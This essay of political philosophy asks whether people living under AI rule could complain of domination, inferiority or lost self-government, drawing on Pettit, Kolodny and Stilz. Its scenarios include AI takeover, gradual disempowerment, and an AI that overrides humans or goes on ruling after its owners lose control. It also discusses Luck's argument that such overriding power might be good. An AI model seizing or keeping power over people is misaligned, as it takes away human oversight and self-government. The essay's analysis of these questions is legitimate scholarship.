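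Luck finds no difference, and suggests giving up the premise that we should want to be free, at least if that means as free as possible. Luck imagines two futures in which humanity uses AI to transform itself, becomes decadent, and decides to attack every alien civilisation that has or is close to having superintelligent AI. In one, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests and stops the attack. The second future is better, although its AI dominates humanity. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", which means as free as we can be while something can still stop us when it is right to do so.

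As a more ordinary example, Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents must have some unchecked power over their children because removing it entirely would deprive the children of intimacy and adequate care. Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children in this respect, and is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would use its power rightly.

Sparrow's claim that a friendly AI would dominate us still holds, and Luck's comparison relies on it. But it doesn't follow that we should not want such an AI to exist, because domination might be bad and still be worth accepting for the sake of something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats parenthood this way. A child's relationship with her parents is usually very valuable as a whole, but not because of their unchecked power over her, and legal rights for children improved family life by reducing that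 power. Similarly, a friendly AI that cured every disease might be well worth having, and it would be better still if people could overrule it.

The story of the two futures also supports a narrower conclusion than Luck draws from it. In Pettit's theory, a basic liberty must be one that everybody can exercise at the same time. If we extend that test to other civilisations, a freedom to exterminate them fails it. An AI whose only power was to prevent massacres would therefore not take away any liberty that people are entitled to. Luck's example is a good argument for that limited power, but a much weaker one for letting an AI decide where people live or whether their elections count.

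Luck asks what we should want to exist, but a complaint needs someone who could have chosen differently. If God exists, nobody chose to create him, whereas governments and companies do choose whether to build a superintelligent AI. They also cannot assume that the AI is good by definition, as Luck can with God. A believer could consistently be glad that God exists and still complain to a government that gave an AI similar power over her.

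### Domination without a takeover

Sparrow and Luck both have a single powerful AI in mind. When disempowerment is gradual, people lose control without anyone seizing it. That alone makes little difference on Pettit's account, because domination depends on who can interfere now, not on how they gained that power. A man who inherits slaves he never wanted is still their master. Likewise, if a long series of sensible decisions leaves one AI system in charge of the police, that system dominates the public as much as if it had staged a coup.

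It is harder to say whether people are dominated if no single system is in charge. Thousands of AI-run firms might outbid people for land and electricity while governments, afraid of falling behind their rivals, follow whatever their AI advisers recommend. Each firm and government would be reacting to the others, and none could change the overall result. Some political theorists believe that people in such conditions can be dominated even without a dominator. In an interview republished by Socialist Viewpoint, William Clare Roberts, who has written a book on Marx's *Capital*, speaks of "the impersonal domination of the market". On this view, everyone in a market, owners included, must adapt to the combined effect of countless decisions that nobody consulted them about. *Slavery with extra steps* (2024) argues that market relations share the specific harm found in slavery, and that Pettit's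 account can be extended to cover them.

Nicholas Vrousalis agrees that capitalism involves domination but denies that structures themselves dominate. In *The Capitalist Cage*, he imagines someone who pushes only women into pits. A man then finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price to pull her out. The man dominates her, while the person who pushed her in is what Vrousalis calls a regulator. Laws and social norms can also play this role by setting up and sustaining one party's power over another. In his view, saying that the structure dominates her confuses what makes the domination possible with the person who dominates.

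On this view there must be dominators, but they don't need a common plan. Vrousalis describes a prison with 990 prisoners and 10 guards. All the guards would be worse off if the prison closed, so each has a selfish reason to enforce discipline. Together they have power over the prisoners, although they never agreed to keep the prison going. Pettit adds that the members of such a group must know they can count on one another. Hostile customers in a café, for example, dominate a stranger when each knows that the others would back him up if he told the stranger to leave. AI systems could dominate people in the same way, without conspiring, if each protected its own position and knew that the others would support it.

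If Arnold is right, competitive pressure is no defence against the charge of domination either. In *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination*, Arnold argues that because markets force capitalists to maximise profits, capitalists must often use their power against workers' interests, and that this makes the power arbitrary. A company that had to replace its staff with AI or go bankrupt would still have arbitrary power over the people it dismissed.

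Vrousalis's position seems better for working out who can complain of domination. A drought affects people in ways they cannot control, but it has no will, and it would be strange to call it their master. A market differs from a drought because people made it and could change it. That is a reason to hold someone responsible for its effects, but it doesn't give the market a will.

People ruined by such a process may still have a complaint. Pettit's example is workers whose skills a new technology makes redundant. Perhaps nobody has wronged them, but they can complain to the state if it could have put things right and did not. If no agent gained unchecked power over them, they would be complaining of poverty or insecurity, not of having a master.

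### Consent by small steps

People could complain of domination even if they had handed control to the AI voluntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example of Pettit's in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When he refuses her a drink tonight, he doesn't dominate her, because she set the terms and can have the keys back tomorrow. But suppose Bob changes the lock and refuses ever to open the cupboard again. He then has unchecked power over it, even though Andrea gave him the keys willingly.

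If disempowerment is gradual, people might make many arrangements like Andrea's and find out too late that they can no longer take back control. Suppose a town lets an AI time its traffic lights, then draft its budget, then direct its police. The council could reverse each decision when it makes it, but fifteen years later nobody in the town hall knows how to do the work, and the council cannot reverse them all. The residents agreed to each step, but they agreed to the final result only if they could see it coming and had a reasonable alternative. If businesses were leaving for neighbouring towns with cheaper, AI-run services, refusing the AI may not have been a reasonable alternative.

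People's continued use of the systems does not show that they consent to them either. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a despot depends on his subjects' obedience, so they can bring him down by withdrawing it. Pettit thinks this is a fallacy. Each subject pays taxes and obeys the law expecting the others to do the same, and because they have no shared plan for stopping, they cannot rely on one another to stop. Billions of people who use AI-run banks and hospitals every day might likewise sustain a system they have no way of ending together.

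Some people would still have fully consented. A resident who understood where the changes were leading and voted for all of them can hardly complain that the council ignored her wishes. Her neighbour, who voted against them, can still complain because the vote helped to make reversal impossible. Pettit's tough-luck test might require her to accept losing an ordinary vote, but part of what makes such a loss acceptable is that the losers can campaign to reverse it.

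A four-year-old living in the town at the time has a stronger complaint than either of them, because nobody asked her anything. Children aren't asked whether they accept the laws they are born under, and we don't usually think this makes them slaves, but they can help change those laws when they grow up. Parents' power over a child also ends, whereas the AI's power over her would not. Her parents could give up their own right to complain, but not hers. The case of people born later is more complicated, because a different policy might have led to different people being born.

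### The complaint in each scenario

Pettit distinguishes three powers by which a state can dominate its citizens: confining them within its borders, singling some out for worse treatment, and choosing as it likes which laws to impose on everyone. These powers help show how the four scenarios differ.

An AI might keep its human wards comfortable, let them travel and treat them all alike, while still choosing the rules they lived under. Their votes would not check its power, because the results would change nothing. A ward could therefore complain of domination even if the AI never gave her an order, the rules were excellent and she never noticed its power over her. She would not have to show that her life was going worse, as she would for the complaints about lost achievement or frustrated desires.

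Controlled subjects live under all three powers, and the AI uses those powers. Their society also fails one of Pettit's conditions for the rule of law, that people can know and understand the law, because they need a machine's help to follow it. So they can complain about both the AI's power and what it does to them.

The complaint of marginal survivors depends on why they are poor. If the AI systems that ignore them could take their homes at any moment and know it, the survivors are dominated, like slaves whose master lives abroad. If they are poor only because thousands of firms outbid them, and no agent or group could interfere with them at will, then on Pettit's account nobody dominates them yet, and their complaint is incapacitation. They are still in danger of domination, since hungry people may have to accept whatever terms the owner of the food sets.

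People ruled by a few humans have the clearest complaint, since they literally have masters. Their rulers could also interfere with them in ways that are hard to detect. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms already threaten republican freedom, because they can subconsciously influence the thought and behaviour of people who have little power over them. These subjects could also complain on the view of Niko Kolodny, a critic of Pettit who thinks the problem is ranking below another person, not exposure to another will as such.

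None of this settles how serious the complaint is. Domination comes in degrees, so we can say that controlled subjects suffer more of it than comfortable wards do. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans still have considerable work to do on how to weigh non-domination against other goods. Pettit has argued that governments should give non-domination priority, because political doctrines work best when they concentrate on a few values and promoting this one brings many other benefits. That gives governments a reason to promote it, but doesn't show whether a ward would do better to accept an AI master than to die at forty. The example of the kind master suggests that domination is only part of what makes a life under someone else's power bad. His slaves are as unfree as the cruel master's slaves, but the cruel master's slaves have far more to complain of because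 of what he does to them.

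## Would humans beneath AI lose their equal standing?

A slave can complain of domination, because his master could interfere with him at any time, and of inferiority, because he ranks below his master. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks inferiority is the more important complaint, and in *The Pecking Order* (2023) he uses it to explain a large part of what people believe about politics. If he is right, people living under AI might complain that they have become its inferiors, as well as of lost achievement or unchecked power. But Kolodny describes inferiority as a relation between human beings, so it is unclear whether anyone could be inferior to an AI.

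### Three kinds of claim

Kolodny thinks most of what people can ask of one another falls into three kinds of claim. People have claims to improvement, meaning that others should improve their situation when the burden of doing so would not be too great. Wilson's (2024) review of *The Pecking Order* gives material goods, physical safety and the chance to hold an office as examples. People also have claims against invasion, which limit what others may do to their bodies and perhaps their property. Finally, they have claims against inferiority, which *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (Sharp, 2023) describes as claims against being set beneath other people in a social hierarchy.

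Kolodny argues for the third kind of claim by showing how much the first two leave unexplained. Many people think that even a state that improved everyone's life as much as anyone could ask, and used force only to protect people's rights, would need some special justification for ruling its subjects. Such a state would have dealt with poverty and violence, so their worry must be about something else. Kolodny thinks they are worried because the state has enormous power over its subjects and yet is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". He argues in the same way about discrimination, corruption and the right to an equal vote. In a summary of the book, Kolodny (2024) calls the case cumulative, so a reader who rejects one example still has to explain the others.

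Comfortable wards are much like the subjects of this ideal state. The AI gives them a good life and does not attack them, so any complaint they still have about its position above them is probably a claim of the third kind.

### Power, authority and regard

Someone can rank below another person because she has less power, less authority or less regard. One person can have more power than another without having power over her. *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny, 2025) describes an imaginary society without taxis where drivers often give lifts to white hitchhikers and never to black ones. A driver who doesn't stop does not seem to interfere with anybody's choices. Still, white hitchhikers have more power than black hitchhikers, because they can get strangers to help them and black hitchhikers cannot.

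Authority, in Kolodny's sense, is power that has become habitual, as when staff routinely follow a manager's instructions. Regard covers respect, courtesy and other people's willingness to serve one's interests. People can receive unequal regard even when they have equal power. Suppose the law punishes assaults on white people more severely than assaults on black people, but both punishments deter attackers equally well. Black people are no less safe than white people, yet Kolodny thinks they have a complaint because the law treats them as less important.

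The extreme cases of unequal standing are bondage, in which a person has a particular master, and caste, in which every member of a higher caste is her superior. An AI that governed people would have power over them. It would gain authority as they got used to obeying it, and it would receive greater regard if companies and officials attended to its requests before anyone else's.

Pettit points out that for Kolodny a difference in power is not enough to make someone inferior. The stronger party must also use the power or welcome having it, or the weaker party must submit to it. Submission includes feeling grateful to the powerful for their restraint, so a ward who was grateful to the AI for leaving her family alone would be submitting to it. Even if she did not submit, an AI that ran the courts and the economy would meet Kolodny's condition by using its power every day.

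### Would anything make rule by AI harmless?

Many unequal relationships are unobjectionable. Kolodny explains this with "tempering factors", features that make a relationship's inequality less objectionable or not objectionable at all. The first is brevity. Airline passengers take orders from the cabin crew, but only until they land. All four scenarios are permanent, so none has this feature.

Being able to leave also helps. A worker with other job offers is less subject to her manager than one with none. Everyone today has to live under some state, but Sharp notes that freer movement across borders would make any particular rulers easier to escape. By the same reasoning, several AI rulers with open borders between them would be slightly better than one. Wards might be allowed to choose among rulers, though controlled subjects would not, but neither could move to a place where people governed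 themselves.

Limits on the power also matter. A teacher can set homework but can't tell a student whom to marry. Comfortable wards do best, because the AI may leave their private lives alone, whereas it supervises almost every area of controlled subjects' lives. Marginal survivors receive few orders, but AI-run firms decide whether they can afford food. For subjects of a few humans, the rulers choose the limits.

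Inequality in one relationship may matter less if the same two people are equals in another, as when a manager and a clerk have equal votes as citizens. It is hard to think of any relationship in which a ward and the AI would be equals. The law could make the AI a citizen with one vote, but this would mean little if votes changed nothing. The same would be true if a small ruling group shared citizenship with its subjects on paper.

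Ordinary states do badly by these standards too, since their power is lasting, extensive and very hard to escape. Kolodny therefore adds further conditions under which officials can rule without being anyone's superior:

- Impersonal reasons justify their power, and they use it only for those reasons.
- The rules they make apply to them too.
- They have to answer to citizens for what they do.
- Citizens have an equal opportunity to influence their decisions.

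An AI might meet the first condition better than human officials do, because it could be free of greed and favouritism. The second is doubtful, since a law about prisons or hospitals would hardly affect it. It would fail the third, because people in all four scenarios can no longer hold their rulers to account.

Kolodny's last condition is that each person has as much opportunity as any other individual to influence how rulers use their power. People ruled by a few humans clearly lack this equal opportunity. But if an AI rules everybody and no human has any influence, every human has as much influence as every other. AI rule then fails the condition only if the AI counts as one of the individuals being compared. Kolodny also leaves open whether equal influence is necessary, so an impartial AI might come closer to meeting his standard than a human dictator would.

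### Can a person be inferior to an AI?

Kolodny's wording seems to exclude AI from relations of inferiority. In passages that Pettit quotes from the book, Kolodny writes that the parties to such a relation must be "individual, natural persons", and that it is "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person below a collective body. Kolodny repeated in 2025 that "only natural individuals can stand in relations of inferiority and superiority to each other", and said that this seems plausible in itself.

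One reason for the restriction is that a ranking requires two parties that can stand above or below each other. A woman can be her neighbour's equal, but it makes little sense to ask whether she is Portugal's. A second reason is that Kolodny traces our dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals, which human language and self-consciousness have transformed. Whether either reason excludes AI depends on what the AI is like.

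Suppose first that the AI is a mechanism, with no point of view and no attitude towards anyone. People living under it might be poor or frightened, but they would no more be its inferiors than people living beside a volcano are inferior to the volcano. But they could still become one another's inferiors. Kolodny says that even if everyone is equally powerless to change a society's institutions, some people have a complaint if those institutions give others more power, authority or regard. An automated economy that no human ran would still create a hierarchy among humans if it gave the descendants of shareholders better medical care and quicker answers.

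If the AI is a person, or enough like one to hold conversations, give orders and expect obedience, Kolodny's reason for excluding Portugal does not obviously apply. If an intelligent alien bought a woman at an auction and kept her as its servant, few people would say she couldn't be its inferior just because it wasn't human. Their relationship would have everything that seems objectionable about bondage. This suggests that what matters is whether the other party is an individual who can take part in a social relationship, and some AI systems might be. Kolodny does not say this himself. An AI that consisted of thousands of copies, constantly merging and dividing, might still be more like Portugal than like the alien.

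There is some evidence about how people would see such a relationship. For *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 American adults to imagine the world ten years from now. Participants considered seven relationships, including teacher and student, supervisor and assistant, and close friends, either between two humans or between a human and a superintelligent AI, depending on the condition. They rated how each party should behave, including how hierarchical the relationship should be. In nearly every human-AI relationship, they thought the human should have at least as much authority as the AI. For example, they thought a human student should have as much authority as her AI teacher.

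So people resist AI authority even in a role where they accept authority from other people. They may regard obeying an AI as a loss of standing, but the finding is equally consistent with their seeing AI as a tool and thinking that tools should not give orders. The survey by Reinecke and colleagues asked about everyday roles, which have limits and which people can usually leave, so it doesn't show how participants would judge permanent rule by an AI.

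Kolodny's theory applies most easily where AI is the instrument of a few humans. He holds that if A controls how B uses its power over C, C is subordinate to A. An AI that enforces its owners' decisions therefore acts like a police force, and its owners are above everyone it controls. The owners are natural persons, and they hold their power permanently and share it with nobody. Every subject could complain of being inferior to them.

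Suppose ten people rule the world through an AI, and one night they lose control of it, but it keeps issuing the same orders. Oddly, on a strict reading of Kolodny, a subject who had a complaint of inferiority loses it that night, although she notices no change. The strict reading has some merit. Someone who receives an insulting letter may reasonably stop feeling insulted when she learns that a faulty program generated it at random. But the comparison works only if nobody is giving the orders. If the AI has goals of its own and expects her to obey, she seems instead to have a new superior. The condition about natural persons is therefore probably too narrow for some kinds of AI, though it may be right for others.

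### When everyone is equally subordinate

If an AI can be someone's superior, it is a weak defence of AI rule to say that wards keep their equal standing because no human is below any other. A landowner who enslaved a whole village and treated all the villagers alike would still be above each of them. Each villager could complain of being below the landowner, even though her neighbours are too. Letting the villagers choose their owner would not help much, since, as Sharp observes, a slave who selects the next master together with a million others is hardly less of a slave.

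The reply is stronger if the AI cannot be anyone's superior, since the wards would then have no superior at all. But Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, argues that people can have a complaint of inferiority without an identifiable superior. An unemployed person has no boss, but she still has a low position in a society that gives employers power over workers. Icardi draws on the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, who thinks social norms can disempower a woman in a sexist society even if she avoids men altogether.

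This would allow wards to complain about a system that nobody runs only if the system favoured some people over others, as it does in each of these examples. Icardi says that structures which disempower some people also empower others, and Kolodny replies that his theory already covers such cases, because employers and men have comparatively more power. If an impersonal system disempowered all humans equally, it would favour nobody, and the wards would need a different complaint, such as the loss of their share in self-government.

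### Could AI deserve a higher standing?

Kolodny objects only to unmerited differences in regard. If AI systems really mattered more than we do, perhaps we would have no complaint about ranking below them. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel sets out three ways they might matter more than we do.

An AI might have far more of whatever makes human beings matter, such as the capacity for happiness, rational thought or flourishing. Schwitzgebel notes that this might not raise its moral status above ours, since we do not think people deserve more consideration for being cleverer or feeling greater joys and sorrows. A natural explanation is that everyone above some threshold has full moral status, however far above it they are. A superintelligent AI would then be our equal. To have higher status, it might need so much more of the relevant capacity that the difference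 became one of kind. Alternatively, its formal status might equal ours while its richer experiences gave its interests more weight in practice, much as some utilitarians think human interests outweigh those of mice.

An AI might instead have some morally important capacity that we lack and cannot imagine. We would then be like sea turtles, which can probably feel pain but can't think about moral rules. Many people believe this is one reason humans matter more than turtles. Schwitzgebel presents such a capacity only as an abstract possibility, but it is hard to rule out for anyone who thinks moral status depends on several capacities, because we have no particular reason to believe that humans have all of them.

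Finally, we might not be able to count AIs the way we count people. If one AI can split into a hundred copies and later merge, it is unclear whether it deserves the consideration due to one person, to a hundred, or to some number in between. For some purposes we might give it more consideration than a single human.

Even if one of these arguments succeeded, it would be about moral status (how much someone's interests count), not social rank (who has power, authority and regard). A medieval serf ranked far below his lord, but his life mattered just as much. Higher moral status also need not bring higher rank. If an AI's life mattered more than a woman's, a firefighter who could save only one of them might have to save the AI, but that would not entitle the AI to decide where the woman lived.

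People might still object to being ruled by an AI even if they had to accept that it deserved more consideration than they did. Kolodny's wording fits this distinction, since he applies "unmerited" to differences in regard but not to differences in power or authority. Even if humans have a higher moral status than dogs, their control over where dogs live is better justified by the fact that dogs could not manage safely in a human town by themselves. Humans, by contrast, ran their own affairs before AI existed.

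The argument from moral superiority still has some force. Van Wietmarschen (2024) notes that philosophers who think people should relate as equals often appeal to the moral equality of persons to explain what this requires. That explanation gives us no reason to demand equality with a being that is not our moral equal. But our complaint may be against the government or company that created the AI, and the people who run it are our equals. One of Schwitzgebel's readers goes further and argues that if AI systems might exceed us in these ways, it would be wrong to create them.

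### Objections to Kolodny's theory

Kolodny regards the republican idea of non-domination as an "unstable amalgam" of two separate concerns, one about invasion and one about hierarchy. He argues that the idea condemns too much. In a well-known example, a giant could crush a village but has no wish to, and goes to live on a hill to leave the villagers in peace. Republicans generally say the giant still dominates them. Kolodny thinks the villagers are not inferior to the giant, because it never uses its power over them. He also argues that the republican idea makes domination inescapable. Pettit answers this charge by distinguishing power someone already has from power they might acquire.

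Pettit also objects that if inferiority depends partly on attitudes, as Kolodny holds, then a wife could escape it by being defiant, and her husband could end it by sincerely regretting his legal power over her. Pettit thinks this puts too much responsibility on the weaker party and makes the case for changing the law much weaker than it should be. The same problem would arise with AI, because a company might train its system to express regret about its power and tell people that they are its equals. On Pettit's view this would not improve their position, and people would have good reason to distrust a theory that implied otherwise. Kolodny could reply that an AI that continued to govern would still be using its power, whatever it said.

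The two theories give similar verdicts in most of the scenarios. They would disagree about an AI that behaved like the giant, withdrawing completely and letting people run their own societies, but those people would not have lost their influence over civilisation. Marginal survivors are a harder case. Icardi quotes Kolodny as saying that one person cannot have greater power or authority over another to the extent that they don't interact. If the AI systems had no dealings with the survivors, the survivors' complaint would have to be about comparative power or regard.

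Jake Zuehl rejects much of this account of hierarchy. According to the abstract of *Kolodny Against Hierarchy* on PhilPeople, Zuehl argues that every hierarchy consists in differences of respect, and that only differences in one kind of respect, "consideration", could be objectionable. If consideration means taking someone's interests into account, an AI that gave full weight to its wards' interests might not subordinate them in any objectionable way, even if it controlled everything. Marginal survivors, whose interests those in power disregard, would then have a much stronger complaint.

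Kolodny's discussion of Gädeke includes an example that can be used against Zuehl. An owner might value and seek out a learned slave's opinions, and the slave would still be socially inferior in other ways. A defender of Zuehl could say that the owner cannot give the slave's interests full consideration while keeping him as property. That may be true of human slavery, which usually serves the owner, but it is less obviously true of an AI that gains nothing from its wards and controls them for what it believes to be their own good.

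Sharp's more basic objection is that Kolodny never says what interest a claim against inferiority protects. Claims to improvement rest on familiar interests, such as leading a flourishing life. Sharp finds it odd that claims against inferiority have no similar basis, and asks why a complaint about being under someone's power should belong with a complaint about receiving less respect. Kolodny can answer that justification has to stop somewhere, and that people who reject these claims will struggle to explain their other political beliefs. Wilson does not think a theory of equality is at fault for including several different concerns. Sharp accepts that the argument is powerful and admits to not knowing what a deeper justification would look like.

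The missing interest matters more for a claims-based view than for Kolodny's own purposes. The tempering factors help us compare hierarchies with each other, but they give us no way to compare a ward's inferiority with an illness, an injury or an early death.

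## Is humanity's loss of self-government a loss to any individual?

Even if an AI could not count as anyone's superior, humans living comfortably as its wards would no longer govern themselves. Many people would probably give this as their first objection to wardship. Yet no single person governs a country, let alone a species, so it is unclear what an individual loses when her group stops running its own affairs.

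The problem arises because claims-based views include the individualist restriction, which says that an objection to a policy counts only if some individual can make it on her own behalf. "Humanity would lose control of its future" is not yet an objection of that kind. *The Paradox of Group Autonomy* (Wellman 2003) describes a related idea, value-individualism, as the view that only individual persons are of ultimate moral value. Someone could reject value-individualism and still accept the restriction, for example by thinking that an old forest matters in itself but that its loss gives nobody a complaint.

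To satisfy the restriction, we have to reduce the group's loss to losses that its members suffer.

### The value of one vote

The obvious reduction is that each person loses her share of influence. Suppose *N* people vote on a question and each of them tosses a fair coin to decide how. One voter settles the result only if all the others split evenly. When *N* is large, the chance of that is approximately

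√(2 / (π*N*))

If everyone else votes independently and is equally likely to choose either of two options, the chance that one person's vote decides the result is about 8 per cent with 101 voters, 1 in 125 with 10,001, and 1 in 112,000 with 8 billion. Even if a voter in the largest group cared about the result as much as about her own life, losing her vote would be no worse for her than a 1-in-112,000 risk of death.

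The coins also make her vote look more powerful than it would be. If each person had a 51 per cent chance of voting yes, the probability of a tie among 8 billion people, written as a decimal, would begin with about 695,000 zeros. Defenders of voting sometimes reply that a decisive vote could benefit billions of people, but under the individualist restriction those benefits strengthen other people's complaints, not hers.

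An example from the philosopher Anna Stilz suggests that people who object to losing self-government are concerned about something other than their chance of deciding a vote. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, imagines that France overthrew Libya's dictator in 2011, annexed the country, ruled it justly and gave Libyans the same rights as French citizens. Each Libyan would then vote alongside 72 million others, instead of 6 million in a democratic Libya. If everyone voted by coin toss, each Libyan's chance of deciding a vote would be about 1 in 10,600 instead of 1 in 3,100. The lower chance is no worse than that of an ordinary German or American, as Stilz points out. Many people would still think the Libyans had a serious objection, and such a small change in the odds can't explain why.

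### Belonging to a group that does well

A person's group can matter to her in ways that have little to do with her vote. Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, describe "encompassing groups", such as nations and some religious communities. Such a group has a culture that covers much of life, from work to marriage, and shapes the tastes and options of people who grow up in it. Members recognise one another as members and treat membership as part of who they are. They belong without having to achieve anything, and the group is too large for all of them to know one another.

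When such a culture decays, its members have fewer good options, and when others despise it, their self-respect suffers. A poet who writes in Welsh, for example, needs people who read Welsh, and her loss if they disappeared would be no smaller if the language had started with more speakers. Margalit and Raz say that a group's size matters only because the fortunes of a larger group affect more people. On a claims-based view, a larger group therefore has more complainants, each with a complaint about as strong as a member of a smaller group would have.

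However, Margalit and Raz think a group's self-government is valuable only as a means to its prosperity and self-respect. If an AI protected Welsh better than a Welsh government would, the poet could not complain on this ground. Humanity is also not an encompassing group. It has no common culture, and people seldom think of being human as what distinguishes them, because everyone they meet is human too. They might think of it that way more often if they lived beside AI systems.

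Margalit and Raz make another point that helps the ward more. They don't think every group needs its own state, but they do think the option of taking part in politics has value in itself for individuals. In normal times nobody is obliged to use it, but a person who doesn't have it lacks a valuable opportunity. A Welsh woman can have this option in a multinational state such as the United Kingdom. If AI systems made all the decisions, no state could offer it to her. Each adult would lose the option, however many others lost it too, though someone who had never wanted to enter politics would lose less than a keen campaigner.

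### Institutions people can see as their own

Stilz distinguishes two interests that people have in their institutions. As "takers" they want the institutions to protect and benefit them, and as "makers" they want to have created those institutions with others. On her view, a state rules legitimately if it protects basic rights and a wide majority of its citizens willingly affirm their cooperation in it. They can then see its institutions as something they have made rather than something imposed on them.

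A tourist in Brazil needs the country to have laws, but if Argentina annexed it, Argentine law would serve her just as well. A Brazilian who values what she and her fellow citizens have built would lose something that equally good Argentine law could not replace. Her loss depends on other people, because there is a shared project only if many of them affirm it. How much she has contributed makes no difference to the loss, since no citizen's contribution is enough to create a state. A larger population need not reduce each person's loss, provided that most of its members are willing to cooperate.

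Humanity's loss of self-government would be no loss to some people. Einstein, for example, reportedly compared his relationship with his government to one with a life insurance company. Stilz replies that most citizens would protest if a foreign power annexed their country, even if it governed them well. But she accepts that the objection to annexation would be much weaker if most people felt as Einstein did.

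Stilz does not require full democracy, only that people affirm their institutions without fear or manipulation and are free to dissent. Controlled subjects could not affirm theirs freely. Wards with free speech and a good life might sincerely approve of the AI that governs them. Stilz does not discuss AI, but her account seems to imply that these wards could like their institutions without being makers of them. On her account, citizens affirm a joint activity. They pay taxes, obey the law and cooperate with the police and the courts, and the state works because they are willing to do so. If machines collected the revenue, kept order and decided every case, the state would no longer need people's cooperation, and wards who approved of it would be more like satisfied customers.

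Stilz's account also suggests that this interest is fairly weak in any one person. She says that one person's interest does not justify redrawing a border, but that the combined interest of a large enough group often does. A strict pairwise view does not allow us to combine interests, so each citizen would have only her own modest complaint.

### Being a joint author

Lovett and Zuehl (2022), in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, explain the loss of self-government as a loss to individuals in the way that best fits AI. They imagine a reliable deity designing an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. If the algorithm replaced the legislature, nobody would gain power over anybody else, since everyone would be equally powerless. Lovett and Zuehl think citizens would still lose joint authorship of their common life.

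They understand autonomy as being the author of one's own life, alone or with others. Two people who share a house jointly intend to paint it blue if each aims for them to paint it together, each has a plan for doing part of the work that is compatible with the other's plan, and each will do her part if she expects the other to do hers. If the house ends up blue because of this intention, they are joint authors of that result. In the same way, Americans who voted for Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 as part of a shared effort to bring in social security could be joint authors of the law that followed.

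A ward would lose authorship of the laws even if she liked every law the AI made, because people author only the laws they help cause. Lovett and Zuehl say that if a third party constantly arranged the world to fulfil people's joint intentions, the result might still not express those intentions. They also reject government by a randomly chosen assembly, even if it passes the laws that everyone else would have supported after careful thought, because most people would have had no part in causing those laws. Voters would therefore not have authored laws made by an AI that perfectly predicted what they wanted.

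Lovett and Zuehl argue that authorship depends on how much the shared intention influences the result, not on how much each person does, so on their view the coin-toss calculation does not extend to it. An intention does not become weaker when more people share it, and each person needs only some influence of her own. A larger population makes disagreement more likely, and people who lose a vote are not authors of the policy they opposed, but they can still be authors of broader arrangements. For example, citizens who disagree about whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service may all intend it to exist.

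This is a good reply to the claim that one voter among billions has nothing to lose, but it does not show that she has a lot to lose. A person who sews one stitch of an enormous tapestry is one of its makers, but it would be odd if that mattered to her as much as making a quilt with three friends. Lovett and Zuehl do not treat the loss as overriding, since they say there would be strong reasons to adopt the algorithm in a society as unjust as ours.

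According to the abstract of James Wilson's *An Autonomy-Based Argument for Democracy*, people who live under common institutions continually direct one another's wills and affect what others are responsible for, so each has a claim to equal authority over the terms of those institutions. This claim doesn't depend on how much influence a person has, so a woman whom officials turn away from a polling station has a complaint even if her candidate wins by a million votes. On Wilson's view, a person under AI rule could make a similar complaint, even though all other humans would lack authority too.

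Joint authorship also explains why it matters little whether the rulers are human. Bales compares disenfranchisement to the loss of "power-with", people's ability to act together for shared ends. People ruled by a few humans lose that ability just as people ruled by an AI do. Survivors living at the margins may keep some of it. For example, if the AI systems ignore a village completely, its residents can still decide together how to share their wells.

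### What the reductions leave out

Even if every member of a group has a complaint, those complaints may not explain everything that is bad about the group's loss. A group can do better or worse without its members doing so. Margalit and Raz point out that an American moon landing might raise the world's admiration for the United States without benefiting any American.

Wellman tries to explain, without giving up value-individualism, why we should respect a group's claim to govern itself. The essay considers three accounts, which appeal to the value of the group itself, its members' autonomy and their well-being. Wellman finds none fully adequate and calls the result the "Paradox of Group Autonomy".

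Each account runs into difficulty. The first gives up value-individualism. The second has to explain how one member's autonomy could give her authority over matters that also belong to everyone else. The third makes self-government depend on good results. Wellman mentions a familiar argument that individuals should run their own lives because each person usually knows most about her own welfare, cares most about it and is best placed to promote it. If we extend this argument to groups, a very capable and benevolent AI would undermine it, because the AI might know more about what was good for the Welsh than the Welsh did and be better able to provide it.

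Suppose everyone in France and Libya had voted together on whether France should annex Libya, and the French majority had approved it. Every individual would have had a vote, but Libya would have had no separate say. Stilz concludes that the Libyans' objection appeals to a group claim, which we cannot reduce to individual rights to vote.

Some committed individualists, such as the philosopher Jeff McMahan, accept that a collective can itself be the victim of some wrongs. McMahan analyses war in terms of what individuals may do to one another, but in a 2005 passage quoted in Davis's *Toward a Collectivist National Defense*, he says that these wrongs are "not entirely reducible to wrongs against individuals". His examples of the goods at stake include collective self-determination. Valliere's term "collective inferiority complaint" suggests another possible complaint that is not reducible to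 those of individuals. A whole people might object to standing below whoever rules it, in addition to any objection its members have to their own low standing.

Davis argues that we cannot find the value of a state's self-government by adding up its citizens' political rights. If we could, Australia's self-government would be worth about five times as much as New Zealand's, simply because Australia has about five times as many people. Davis borrows an idea from the philosopher G. E. Moore, that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. If two parts are worth *x* and *y*, the whole is worth

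*x* + *y* + *z*

where *z* belongs only to the whole, like the harmony of an orchestra. Davis thinks *z* is roughly the same for every minimally just state, whatever its population. An AI takeover that ended self-government everywhere would then destroy one such value for each of these states. But no citizen would bear the loss of *z*, so on a claims-based view nobody could complain of it.

### What a claims-based view can do with the remainder

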